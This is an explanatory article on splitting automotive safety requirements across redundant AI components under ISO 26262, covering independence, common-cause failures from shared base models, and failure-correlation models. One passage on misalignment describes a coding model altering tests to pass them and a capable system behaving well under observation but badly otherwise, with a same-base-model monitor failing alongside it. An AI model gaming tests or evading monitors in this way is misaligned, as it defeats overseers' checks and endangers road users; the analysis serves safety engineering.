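# Splitting a safety requirement across redundant AI components: ASIL decomposition, independence and correlated failures

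## Integrity levels, redundancy and failures with a shared cause

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the current, second edition in 2018. According to Part 1, which defines its terms, the standard adapts the older IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Becker, Brewer and colleagues, in *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, attribute the development of ISO 26262 to the growing complexity and software content of cars.

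"Functional safety" means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. A steering motor that turns the wheels without a command is such a hazard. A camera that works as designed but whose range is too short for motorway speeds has a problem of nominal performance, which Part 9 of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) excludes from its scope. Wording and clause numbers may soon change, because ISO has sent a draft third edition of Part 6, on software, to its members for comment and lists Part 9 as due for revision.

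### From a hazard to an integrity level

The standard uses four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) to grade the rigour a safety requirement needs, from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent). The level below A is QM (quality management), for which ordinary quality processes are enough.

Engineers derive the integrity level from the hazard. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Steer-by-Wire Steering System* (Becker, Brewer and colleagues, 2018) did this for the US road safety agency NHTSA. In a steer-by-wire car, sensors read the steering wheel and an electric motor turns the road wheels, with no mechanical link between the two in normal use. One hazard is that the car steers by itself. The analysts assumed this happens on a country road at 100 to 130 km/h, where the likely crash is a head-on collision, and rated three factors.

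| Factor | Scale | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Severity: how badly the crash would injure people | S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal) | S3 |
| Exposure: how often a car is in this situation | E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability) | E4: more than 10% of driving time |
| Controllability: how well the people involved could avert the harm | C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control) | C3 |

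A lookup table then turns the ratings into an ASIL. S3, E4 and C3 together give ASIL D, and none of the table's other 35 combinations does. The ASIL depends only on the sum of the three class numbers. Ten gives D, nine gives C, eight gives B, seven gives A and anything lower gives QM. If the analysts had judged that drivers could normally control the swerve (C2), the result in this situation would have been ASIL C. A hazard that can occur in several situations gets the highest ASIL found for any of them.

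The analysts derived a safety goal from the hazard and rated it ASIL D. This top-level requirement was that the system must "prevent unintended self-steering in any direction under all vehicle operating conditions". They gave lower ratings to misleading feedback at the steering wheel (ASIL B) and extra drag from the rear wheels (ASIL A).

Automation affects controllability more than the other ASIL factors. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) expects some systems to move to higher ASILs as human drivers become less available to intervene.

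*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that every requirement derived from a safety goal inherits the goal's ASIL, and that a requirement serving several goals takes the highest of their levels. A neural network that serves an ASIL D goal must therefore meet ASIL D, which is very hard for a component whose behaviour nobody wrote down line by line. Engineers can avoid this through ASIL decomposition, in which they replace the single requirement with redundant requirements, usually at lower levels. They assign these to elements that can each satisfy the original requirement and that are sufficiently independent of each other.

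### Why a copy helps against some failures only

A random hardware failure, such as a worn solder joint cracking or a memory chip dying, happens unpredictably during the life of a part, but follows a probability distribution that engineers can estimate reasonably well. *ISO 26262 Definitions*, the software vendor Ansys' version of the standard's terms, describes a systematic failure as one that arises "in a deterministic way during development, manufacturing, or maintenance". In an example from Becker and colleagues' steering study, the driver and another vehicle system both request steering in the same direction, and a flaw in the control module's logic adds the two requests together. The car then turns too far, and will do so every time the same conditions recur.

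Duplicating an element works well against random failures. If two controllers fail independently, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000 in a given hour, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 100 million. Becker and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which three controllers vote on the output. When one disagrees with the other two, the system treats it as faulty and blocks it, and the car can still steer.

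If all three run the same flawed program, they compute the same wrong torque on the input that triggers the flaw. The vote is unanimous, so nothing blocks the command. The chance of a joint failure is the chance of meeting that input, and a fourth or fifth copy would not lower it. Lohn notes that human operators, unlike copies of software, are diverse, which gives some assurance against a failure that affects a whole fleet at once.

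ASIL decomposition, as ISO notes in its definition, does not apply to the requirements for random hardware failures, which stay unchanged. Splitting a requirement lets engineers apply less rigour against systematic failures, but an identical copy of a component gives no protection against those failures.

A trained neural network's failures are systematic. Training fixes its weights, the numbers that determine its output, and every copy has the same weights, so every copy misclassifies the same images. Language models often add random sampling, so two runs on the same input can give different answers. Both answers still come from the same distribution, so an error that is likely in one run is likely in the other.

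When a network misses a pedestrian while running exactly as built, "failure" may be the wrong word, because the error looks more like poor nominal performance. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) treats the unintended output of a machine-learning component like a component failure. Without some such step, the standard's reasoning about redundancy would not apply to AI.

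### Dependent failures and independence

The multiplication in the example of the two controllers was legitimate only because their failures were independent. Dependent failures are failures for which it gives the wrong answer:

P(A and B both fail) ≠ P(A fails) × P(B fails)

Strictly, two elements are also dependent if they fail together less often than the product of their individual failure probabilities predicts, but only a joint probability above that product is a safety concern. Dependent failures take only two forms, common-cause and cascading, as the certification firm exida notes in its guide to the terms.

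A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more elements that results directly from a single event or root cause. For example, if two steering controllers share one power supply, both fail at the same moment when the supply drops out. The guidelines for steer-by-wire systems that iTeh summarises under the title *Road vehicles* therefore emphasise redundant power supplies as well as redundant control paths.

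In a cascading failure, the failure of one element causes another to fail. In exida's example, an arithmetic overflow makes a software component output an invalid vehicle speed. If the steering controller receives that value in a message and computes its torque from it, the steering fails too, although the controller itself had no fault. A cascade can also lead to a common-cause failure, for instance when two redundant controllers both rely on the corrupted speed.

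ISO defines a common mode failure as a common-cause failure in which several elements fail in the same manner. In one of its examples, a system compares the readings of two temperature sensors and treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault. The comparison catches drift in one sensor, but if both drift the same way, the difference stays under 5 °C and the system keeps using a wrong temperature. This is the form of common-cause failure to worry about in AI components, because comparing two outputs doesn't reveal an error when both are wrong in the same way.

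People often confuse two terms for the absence of these failures. *Freedom from interference* is the absence of cascading failures that could violate a safety requirement. *Independence* is the absence of both cascading and common-cause failures that could violate one. (exida works from the 2011 edition and writes "safety goal" instead of "safety requirement".) Both definitions allow harmless failures. Two elements can be free from interference even if one sometimes makes the other fail, as long as this cannot violate a safety requirement.

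Redundant AI components can have freedom from interference without being independent. If two pedestrian detectors run on separate processors, with separate memory and power, and exchange no messages, neither can make the other fail, so they have freedom from interference. But if both contain the same trained network, they will miss the same pedestrians, so they are not independent. Decomposition requires independence, which engineers establish through a dependent failure analysis. The glossary in Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* describes this analysis as a search for single events or causes that could bypass or invalidate the independence.

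### What AI components have in common

Training a large AI model usually begins with pretraining, a long phase in which the network learns from a very large general collection of text, images or video, for instance by predicting the next word. Developers fill these collections largely from the public web, so two companies that share no data with each other can still train on many of the same pages. Developers of perception networks for cars also often use the same public image and driving datasets. Networks trained on the same data can therefore share the same weaknesses. If these datasets contain hardly any pictures of wheelchair users crossing a road at night, two detectors trained on them may both fail to detect one, even though different engineers built them.

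Pretraining produces a base model. Because pretraining is expensive, a developer who needs a component for a particular job will often take an existing base model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset for that job. Fine-tuning may change the model's weights only slightly. The same base model can end up in both the component that plans a vehicle's path and the monitor that checks the plan, even when the two have different product names and suppliers. The two components then share not only data but also a learned way of representing the world, including any errors in it. An attacker who tampers with the base model can also affect every component built from it.

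Components can also share a training objective, such as a loss that counts errors against a set of labels or a reward that scores behaviour. Suppose two detectors have different data and different base models, but both learn to reproduce the labels of human annotators who were told to skip people behind glass doors. Each detector then scores best by ignoring those people. Something similar can happen when developers train language models on human approval. Hurried raters reward answers that look right, whether or not they are, so two models from separate laboratories can both learn to give plausible wrong answers.

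A flawed objective can also lead to misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing tests may learn to alter the tests. Misalignment complicates failure models taken from hardware, where a part does not choose when to fail. A capable system with an unintended aim might behave well under observation and badly otherwise, so its failures would be concentrated where the safeguards are weakest. If the monitor has the same aim, or just the same inability to recognise the behaviour as harmful, both fail at the same time.

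Developers cannot count on any single safeguard to stop such behaviour, so they combine several in a layered defence, also called defence in depth, where harm occurs only if every safeguard fails. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, a monitor checks its outputs or actions, access controls limit which files and tools it can reach, and a person reviews what the monitor flags. Unlike the three voting controllers, these layers do different jobs, but multiplying their failure rates still assumes that they fail independently. The monitor, however, may itself be a language model, possibly built on the same base model as the system it monitors.

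Writers on machine learning in cars recognised early that redundant components should differ. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) lists two ways they can differ, in the type of model and in the training data. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* calls for three or more components with different models, different learning data and different development teams. This is stricter, but on a lenient reading three teams could satisfy it by fine-tuning one base model on separate datasets.

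In *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026) outline a driving system with a separate encoder for each type of sensor, such as camera and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). The encoders feed one shared internal representation so that the system can keep working if a sensor degrades. They argue that the independence of the encoders "structurally parallels" the standard's requirement of freedom from common-cause failures. The design is a plausible defence against a broken sensor, though the paper is a concept and reports no experiments. In the implementation they describe, however, the system projects the lidar points onto the camera's image, and a single transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, converts the combined data for a single backbone network. A calibration error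 between the sensors, or a flaw in the common network, would affect both signals at once. Kirchner and colleagues leave verifying that the representations are independent to future work.

Verifying independence is the hard part of any decomposition claim. An assessor can inspect separate processors, suppliers and sensors, but an architecture diagram doesn't show the overlap between two sets of trained weights. It is unclear whether components with this much in common can count as independent.

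## What the standard requires before a requirement may be split

Clause 5 of ISO 26262 Part 9 sets the rules for ASIL decomposition, and clause 7 covers the dependent failure analysis that must support it. Decomposition is optional, and *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition* (Favaro and Piovesan, 2011) lists the belief that it is mandatory among ten common misconceptions. According to *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020), architects choose decomposition when an element is too complex to meet a high ASIL, when meeting it would cost too much, or when the element's developers did not follow ISO 26262. All three can be true of a neural network.

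### The procedure

Engineers start from one safety requirement, its ASIL and a description of the architecture at the level where they want to split the requirement. That level can be the functional concept, the technical design, the hardware or the software.

They then replace the requirement with two or more redundant ones. Each has to satisfy the initial requirement by itself, so dividing the work between them does not count. If one network detects pedestrians and another detects cyclists, neither can meet a requirement to brake for both. *ASILデコンポジション (2)* (sakurai, 2018), a post on a Japanese functional safety blog, gives an example in which the two redundant requirements have exactly the same wording. Favaro and Piovesan add that both elements must bring about the same safe state, a condition in which the hazard no longer threatens anyone, such as a motor being off.

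Next, the engineers allocate the redundant requirements to separate elements, choose one of the permitted combinations of ASILs and carry out the dependent failure analysis. According to *ASIL Decomposition*, an unsigned set of web notes, this analysis has to identify the possible sources of a dependent failure, the path by which each source affects both elements, and the countermeasures that block the path. For two pedestrian detectors, one source might be a public dataset with wrong labels, and the path would be the training of both networks on that dataset.

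If the analysis cannot establish sufficient independence, each redundant requirement inherits the initial ASIL, as Sari and Reuss (2019) explain in *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems*. For an ASIL D requirement, the manufacturer then has to develop two elements at ASIL D instead of one.

ISO 26262 does not recommend a particular phase for the split. *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* (2019) argues for making it as early as possible, preferably in the functional safety concept, where engineers first assign safety requirements to parts of the architecture. But at that stage, developers of AI components may not have chosen the training data or base models. The engineers can only assume that the components will be independent, and they have to check this once the components exist.

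### The permitted combinations

No Magic, a maker of modelling software, lists the valid combinations in its manual.

| Initial ASIL | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| A | A(A) + QM(A) |

In a label such as B(D), B is the level of rigour that the element needs against systematic failures, and D is the ASIL before the split, which engineers keep on record because several duties still depend on it. Engineers can split a requirement more than once. B(D) can become A(D) + A(D), so two rounds can turn one ASIL D requirement into four at A(D). All four elements then have to be sufficiently independent of one another.

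Azevedo, Parker and colleagues, in *Assisted Assignment of Automotive Safety Requirements*, describe the table as arithmetic. QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, and the levels of the redundant elements must add up to at least the initial level. Their software tool finds which elements may share an ASIL by searching for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause a hazard. A failure that can cause the hazard alone gets the full ASIL, while two failures that cause it only when they occur together can share the ASIL.

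Azevedo and colleagues give the example of an electronic brake pedal with two outputs. The car fails to brake only if both outputs go silent, and for illustration they rate that hazard ASIL D. The levels assigned to the two failures must therefore add up to 4. They assume costs of 0, 10, 20, 40 and 50 for QM to D, based on anecdotal evidence that the largest jump comes between B and C. Assigning ASIL B to each failure is then cheapest, with a total cost of 50 for the pedal (including its other failures) against 60 or 70 for the alternatives. The cost scale leaves out the work of making the two elements independent and proving it, which they tell designers to consider separately.

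Cut sets also show why a common cause invalidates a split. If one event stops both outputs, that event is enough to cause the hazard and needs the initial ASIL. The same applies to anything that combines the outputs of redundant elements. Kirchner and colleagues compare the learned mechanism that merges the camera and lidar signals in their transformer to a hardware voter. If that mechanism alone can produce a dangerous output, it needs the initial ASIL, however independent the two encoders are.

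### A worked example

Favaro and Piovesan work through an example of splitting a safety requirement for an electric motor, without specifying what the motor does in the car. They based the example on a draft of the standard's first edition, but Omnex's *ISO 26262 2018 Overview for Engineers* (2019), a set of training slides on the current edition, repeats it with an ASIL C goal.

A microprocessor reads several sensors and, for certain combinations of values, commands a driver circuit to run a motor. The safety goal, rated ASIL D, is that a wrong combination of sensor values must not start the motor. In the safe state, the motor is off.

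Every part that could violate the goal inherits ASIL D. Each sensor measures something different, and one wrong reading could start the motor, so all the sensors need ASIL D, as does the software. The driver circuit does not need it, because this type of motor turns only if its three windings receive precisely timed signals, which a broken driver could not produce by accident. The driver, the motor and the command line between driver and processor therefore drop to QM without any decomposition.

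Suppose the hazard analysis also shows that an unwanted start is dangerous only above a certain speed. The engineers add a speed sensor and a mechanism that keeps the motor off above that speed. A dangerous start now takes two failures, because it happens only if the main software wrongly commands the motor to start and the mechanism fails to block the command. The mechanism makes a split possible, but adding it does not by itself lower any ASIL.

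The engineers now have two redundant requirements. The microprocessor must not wrongly start the motor above the speed limit, and a separate safety element must disable the motor driver above that limit. For the safety element they choose a programmable gate array, a chip whose logic they set once. It has no operating system, has its own clock and power supply, and costs about a tenth as much as a full microprocessor. It receives the speed signal and turns off the motor driver through a separate line. The safety element gets D(D), and the application software on the microprocessor gets QM(D). The speed sensor also needs ASIL D because the cut-off depends on it.

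In the dependent failure analysis, the engineers can argue that a bug in the main program cannot disable the cut-off and that a power fault in one chip does not reach the other. They must also check what the two chips still share, such as the circuit board or a source of electrical interference. If nothing shared can make both fail dangerously, the split is complete.

Favaro and Piovesan also consider the other combinations. B(D) + B(D) would need two equivalent processors with software developed by different methods, which they call prohibitively expensive. C(D) + A(D) would put more of the burden on the microprocessor and less on the safety chip. This can make sense if a project must reuse an older safety chip that is too simple for more complex safety functions.

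### The same example when it fails

To save the cost of the extra chip, the engineers might run the cut-off as a second program on the microprocessor. They would again rate the cut-off D(D) and the application software QM(D). The two requirements would not change, and each program could still satisfy the initial requirement by itself.

However, both programs now use the same operating system, firmware, memory and arithmetic unit. If the application software overwrites the memory where the cut-off program stores the speed, the cut-off program may read walking pace while the car is on a motorway. The same bug could start the motor. Unless the engineers can rule out such failures, they must develop both programs to ASIL D, including the application software they had hoped to develop at QM. The engineers find too many problems of this kind and move the cut-off to separate hardware. Favaro and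 Piovesan warn that splitting in software is often harder and more expensive than splitting in hardware.

Separate hardware would not be enough if both chips ran neural networks fine-tuned from the same base model. The engineers would have to show that errors common to the two networks could not violate the safety goal, or develop both networks at ASIL D.

The motor example is also easier than most of automated driving, because switching the motor off is safe. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* points out that the standard tacitly assumes such a safe state, whereas an automated vehicle has to keep operating after a fault. Its redundant element therefore can't be a cheap chip that only cuts the power. The element has to be able to drive, at least long enough to stop somewhere safe. It may well need learned components of its own, which would make it much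 harder to keep the two elements different.

### What a split leaves unchanged

The targets for random hardware failures stay at the initial ASIL. Citing clause 5.4.5, sakurai explains that QM(D) for a microcontroller means ASIL D for random hardware failures and QM for systematic ones. The microprocessor in the motor example must therefore still meet the ASIL D hardware targets, even though its application software needs only ordinary quality processes. D'Ambrosio and Debouk (2013), who took part in developing the standard, confirm in *ASIL Decomposition* that this was the intention.

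The same reader also cites clause 5.4.12, under which engineers follow the original ASIL from the point where they integrate the split elements. Two networks at ASIL B(D) would therefore need ASIL D integration tests as a pair. Since the safety goal keeps its ASIL, the independent reviews and the safety assessment should also stay at ASIL D.

Omnex notes that after splitting an ASIL D requirement, developers must still treat their software tools as tools for ASIL D work. For neural networks, these would presumably include the training software, since a fault in it could affect both networks.

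Engineers normally cannot lower a requirement's ASIL by splitting it across identical copies of software. According to Azevedo and colleagues, sharing an ASIL requires two "independent, heterogeneous components", and Favaro and Piovesan expect the B(D) + B(D) version of their motor controller to need different software on each processor. If engineers ran one trained network on two chips, the network's requirement would stay at its initial ASIL.

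### ASILs are not failure probabilities

The levels are not probabilities, although they add up in a similar way. Adding 2 and 2 to get 4 resembles multiplying 1 in 100 by 1 in 100 to get 1 in 10,000, since multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents. If the levels were probabilities, two ASIL B elements would reach ASIL D because they would so rarely fail together.

For software, an ASIL determines how carefully developers have to work and does not measure how often the software fails. Azevedo and colleagues explain that engineers use ASILs for software because techniques for estimating its failure probability are immature. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki count 83 methods in the standard's part on software, from coding guidelines to ways of deriving test cases, which the standard recommends more or less strongly depending on the ASIL.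 Developers do not have to measure the resulting error rate. Engineers therefore have no two failure probabilities to multiply, and even if they did, multiplying them would assume the independence they still have to prove. The standard does set numerical targets for random hardware failures, but decomposition does not change them.

The standard also doesn't give a number for "sufficient" independence. Favaro and Piovesan call decomposition a qualitative concept, and exida turns the definitions of dependent failures into a flowchart for deciding whether two elements are independent. Engineers argue from the dependent failure analysis that no remaining shared cause or cascade could violate the requirement, and an assessor accepts or rejects the argument. This works reasonably well for a power supply, which two elements either share or don't. It is harder to apply to two neural networks, which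 may share some errors and not others, because ISO 26262 sets no limit on the overlap.

D'Ambrosio and Debouk found that companies did not always apply decomposition as intended. They suggest this may be because carmakers have to divide a system into parts and write requirements for suppliers, and because some designers build a system up from components that already have an ASIL. A team would make this second mistake if it bought two pedestrian detectors, each advertised as suitable for ASIL B, and claimed ASIL D for the pair. As Favaro and Piovesan note, a hardware element can only be suitable for requirements up to a certain ASIL *in a given system*. A supplier cannot know in advance what its detector will share with the other.

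### Whether the rule covers learned components

The rule's wording does not restrict decomposition to hand-written software. According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), neither ISO 26262 nor its companion standard ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise when a function works as designed but does not perform well enough.

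A detector can miss a pedestrian without malfunctioning, so many errors of a learned component fall under ISO 21448. Two detectors that miss the same people might therefore pass an analysis limited to malfunctions. Sari and Reuss extend the dependent failure analysis to cover such performance shortcomings. They apply decomposition to the whole chain of an automated driving system, from camera, radar and lidar through perception to decision-making. Anyone who splits a safety requirement between AI components needs a similar extension, even if ISO 26262, read strictly, does not require it.

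It is also unclear what a level such as B(D) requires of a neural network. Salay and Czarnecki examined how many of the standard's verification and testing methods remain usable when a component lacks properties the standard assumes. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it.

| Component | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
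| No specification, but people can interpret how it works | 50% | 52% |
| Has a specification, but people cannot interpret how it works | 26% | 97% |

Engineers usually cannot write a complete definition of what a pedestrian looks like for a network that recognises pedestrians, or read the network's reasoning from its weights. If ASIL B stands for a certain amount of rigour, and many of the methods that supply it do not work on such a network, then a B(D) rating for the network has little settled meaning, and combining two such ratings to reach ASIL D makes the problem worse.

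### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), which ISO published in December 2024, addresses part of this gap. It is a publicly available specification, which has less standing than a full international standard. It covers "output insufficiencies" of AI elements as well as systematic errors and random hardware errors, so it covers a missed pedestrian even when nothing has malfunctioned. The August 2024 draft applies the guidance both to AI that performs a vehicle function and to AI that serves as a safety mechanism.

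ISO/PAS 8800 does not replace the rules on decomposition. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a model that estimates battery charge, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models, while ISO 26262 still covers the vehicle function as a whole and all non-AI elements. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) adds that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already broken down the vehicle's risk target and assigned a share to the AI component. If they split a requirement between two AI systems, they do so at that earlier stage. In its introduction to the draft, ISO says that the document tailors or extends Parts 4, 6 and 8 of ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems. Part 9 is not among them, which suggests that its condition of sufficient independence applies to AI unchanged.

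The specification does discuss redundancy inside an AI system, in a section of Annex G on "measures for architectural redundancy", but the annex is informative, so it offers guidance and imposes no requirements. The draft cites ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a technical report that is not specific to cars, as the source of the redundancy patterns it adapts. That report's measures include diversity and ensembles, in which several models contribute to one output.

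ISO also concedes in the draft that AI varies too much and changes too fast for detailed requirements on what makes the remaining risk acceptable, so it asks developers for a safety argument specific to their project. An engineer can cite ISO/PAS 8800 as a reason to consider redundant networks, but still has to provide evidence that two particular networks are independent. ISO/PAS 8800 gives even less guidance on misalignment. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) notes that it covers value alignment in only a few short sections, and judges existing solutions incomplete for large language models in vehicles.

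The planned revision of Part 9 may settle some of this, but no draft appears to be public, so it is not yet known whether the revision will cover redundant AI components. Any claim made today has to rest on the 2018 edition.

### An early proposal for redundant networks

Before ISO/PAS 8800, engineers had to work out for themselves how redundant networks might fit the standard. The standard's part on hardware classes three or more independent faults occurring together as a "safe fault" that needs no safety measures. Drawing on this, Morikawa and Matsubara suggested in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* that simultaneous wrong outputs from three or more redundant networks might also count as a safe fault. Each network would detect its own faults and stop its output before it could interfere with the others. The networks could differ in their inputs and functions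 instead of their models, data and teams.

Morikawa and Matsubara's proposal applies a rule for hardware faults to systematic errors. It depends on the three networks failing independently, which they did not test. They knew of no way to lower an ASIL after the hazard analysis other than the decomposition in Part 9, so they cautioned that each network might still need measures against systematic failures at the original ASIL. They also described a simpler alternative in which a monitor meets the full ASIL and the network needs only QM, but this also requires the monitor and the network to be sufficiently independent.

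## Calculating what a shared failure costs

ISO 26262 gives no figure for sufficient independence, but if we know how often two elements fail together, we can calculate how much their shared failures increase the risk. The same calculation shows how rare shared failures must be before multiplying the two elements' failure probabilities gives a usable answer.

Multiplying the failure rates of two programs is attractive because it greatly reduces the testing needed. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that it takes about 4,600 demands without a failure to show, with 99% confidence, that a program fails on no more than 1 in 1,000. A limit of 1 in 10,000 takes ten times as many, and showing that a pair of programs fails together at most once in a million demands would take about 4.6 million. If the two programs failed independently, an engineer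 could instead test each to 1 in 1,000 and multiply the two rates.

### The joint failure probability

Take two pedestrian detectors, either of which can trigger the brakes by itself. The car fails to brake for a pedestrian only if both detectors miss. For each input, write 1 for a detector that misses and 0 for one that does not. The product of the two numbers is 1 only when both miss, so the joint failure probability is the average of that product. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance:

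P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the detectors fail together more often than chance would produce, and negative if they do so less often. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the failure correlation φ, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 if both detectors fail on exactly the same inputs. A record of ones and zeros that averages p has variance p(1−p). If both detectors fail with the same probability p, the covariance is therefore φp(1−p), and

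P(both fail) = p² + φp(1−p)

With p = 0.0001, the formula gives these results:

| φ | Probability that both fail | Multiple of the independent prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁸ | 1 |
| 0.01 | about 10⁻⁶ | about 100 |
| 0.6 | about 6 × 10⁻⁵ | about 6,000 |
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 |

A correlation of 0.01, which would be negligible in most fields, makes joint failure here a hundred times as likely as it would be if the elements failed independently. The correlated term exceeds the independent term when φ is greater than roughly p, so even φ = 0.0001 doubles the result. The more reliable the elements are, the less correlation it takes to invalidate multiplying their failure probabilities.

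Dividing the formula by p gives the chance that B fails when A has failed, which is p + φ(1−p). At φ = 0.6, B misses about 60% of the pedestrians that A misses, so adding B removes only about 40% of the failures.

In the worst case, φ = 1, the joint probability is p and redundancy adds nothing. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, illustrates this with emergency cooling pumps. If one demand in ten comes under conditions that prevent every pump of a given type from starting, and all of them start under any other conditions, adding a second pump of that type leaves the system's failure probability at 0.1. Two copies of one trained detector that receive the same image also fail together.

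### The beta-factor model

Hardware engineers often account for shared failures with the beta-factor model. They assume that a fraction β of each element's failures comes from causes that strike all the elements at once, and that the rest are independent. For two elements this gives

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1−β)p)²

With β = 0.1 and p = 0.0001, the first term is 10⁻⁵ and the second is less than a thousandth of that. When failures are rare and the two elements are equally reliable, β and φ are almost equal.

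Rausand and Lundteigen write in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that the nuclear industry led this kind of modelling, beginning with the US *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. Littlewood cites a British hardware study from 1981 that had some data for values of β between 0.07 and 0.4. In the study's example, a system of three components works as long as at least two of them work, and its probability of failure must be at most 0.001. If failures were independent, each component could have a failure probability of up to 0.018. Allowing for common causes, the study puts the realistic requirement at 0.005, which corresponds to a β of about 0.19.

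The model covers only single failures and failures of the whole group, according to PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*. It leaves out a cause that defeats two detectors out of three, even though two wrong detectors are enough to win a majority vote. The alpha-factor model includes such cases by assigning separate probabilities to exactly two failures, exactly three and so on.

Littlewood also doubts that β stays constant as components improve. Suppose two elements each fail once in 1,000 demands, and a tenth of those failures come from a common cause. If engineers cut the separate failures by a factor of ten but don't reduce the common-cause failures, each element fails about a fifth as often as before. The pair still fails about once in 10,000 demands, and β rises from 0.1 to 0.53. Further training could have this effect on two networks if it corrects the errors unique to each but not those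 they inherited from a shared base model. Reusing a β measured before that training would greatly underestimate the risk.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

The beta-factor model does not explain why components fail together. For hardware, the cause may be heat or a power cut, but separately written programs also fail together without such a shared event.

This matters for N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program to the same specification and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs. If the versions failed independently and rarely, the probability of a wrong majority would fall exponentially with the number of versions (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why we shouldn't expect the versions to fail independently.

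They imagine a population of all the programs that programmers might write for the specification. Each team's program is a random draw from it, independent of the other teams' draws. For any input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of programs in the population that fail on x. Later writers call this the difficulty function. Two programs drawn at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². To find the probability for an input nobody knows in advance, average over all inputs, weighting each by how often it occurs:

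P(both fail) = average of θ(x)² = p² + variance of θ(x)

Here p, the average of θ(x), is the probability that a single randomly drawn program fails. A variance cannot be negative, so the average probability that both programs in a randomly drawn pair fail is at least p². It equals p² only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications. If one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

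They illustrate the point with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If both conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both do so with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26 instead of 0.25. Neither coin affects the other, so the whole difference comes from the condition they share.

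The effect can be much larger with pedestrian detectors. Suppose a detector fails half the time on 1% of inputs, perhaps people partly hidden behind parked cars at night, and one time in 10,000 on the other 99%.

- One detector fails with probability 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0051.
- If failures were independent, both would fail with probability 0.0051² ≈ 0.000026, or about 1 in 38,000.
- They actually both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.0001² ≈ 0.0025, or 1 in 400.

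Although the components in this example share no code or data, joint failure is about 96 times as likely as it would be if they failed independently. Almost all joint failures come from the hard 1%. The corresponding φ is about 0.49.

Whether adding detectors helps depends on how the system combines their outputs. If any one detector can trigger the brakes, a third halves the joint failure probability to 1 in 800. If the system takes a majority vote, more detectors barely help. Each detector is wrong half the time on the hard inputs, and so is a majority vote of 3 or 101 detectors, so the system still fails on about 0.5% of all inputs. On inputs that more than half the population gets wrong, a majority vote is wrong more often than a single detector. At θ = 0.6, for example, a majority vote of three is wrong 65% of the time, compared with 60% for one detector.

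Eckhardt and Lee also calculated a milder case, in which no program fails on about 99% of inputs, only a tenth of programs fail on the hardest inputs, and a single program fails with probability 0.0002. If programs failed independently, a vote among five would have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹. Because difficulty varies between inputs, reaching that level takes 17 programs. Eckhardt and Lee had to invent these values because there was little evidence from which to estimate θ. In 2001, Littlewood and colleagues still considered it unlikely that anyone could estimate θ for a new project, since that would take many independently developed programs. They use the model to understand why programs fail together, and insist that engineers measure the reliability of the actual pair.

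It is too optimistic to treat two networks fine-tuned from the same base model as independent draws from the population of all possible networks. An analyst can still use the probability model by restricting the population to networks fine-tuned from that base model. Most of these may fail on an input that the base model gets wrong and succeed on one it gets right. The values of θ then lie closer to 0 and 1, so for the same p, their variance is higher and joint failure is more likely.

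### Methods with different weaknesses

In Eckhardt and Lee's model all the programs come from one population, so the same inputs are hard for every team. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, consider elements built by different methods, each with its own difficulty function. For methods A and B, with average failure probabilities p_A and p_B,

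P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + covariance of θ_A(x) and θ_B(x)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

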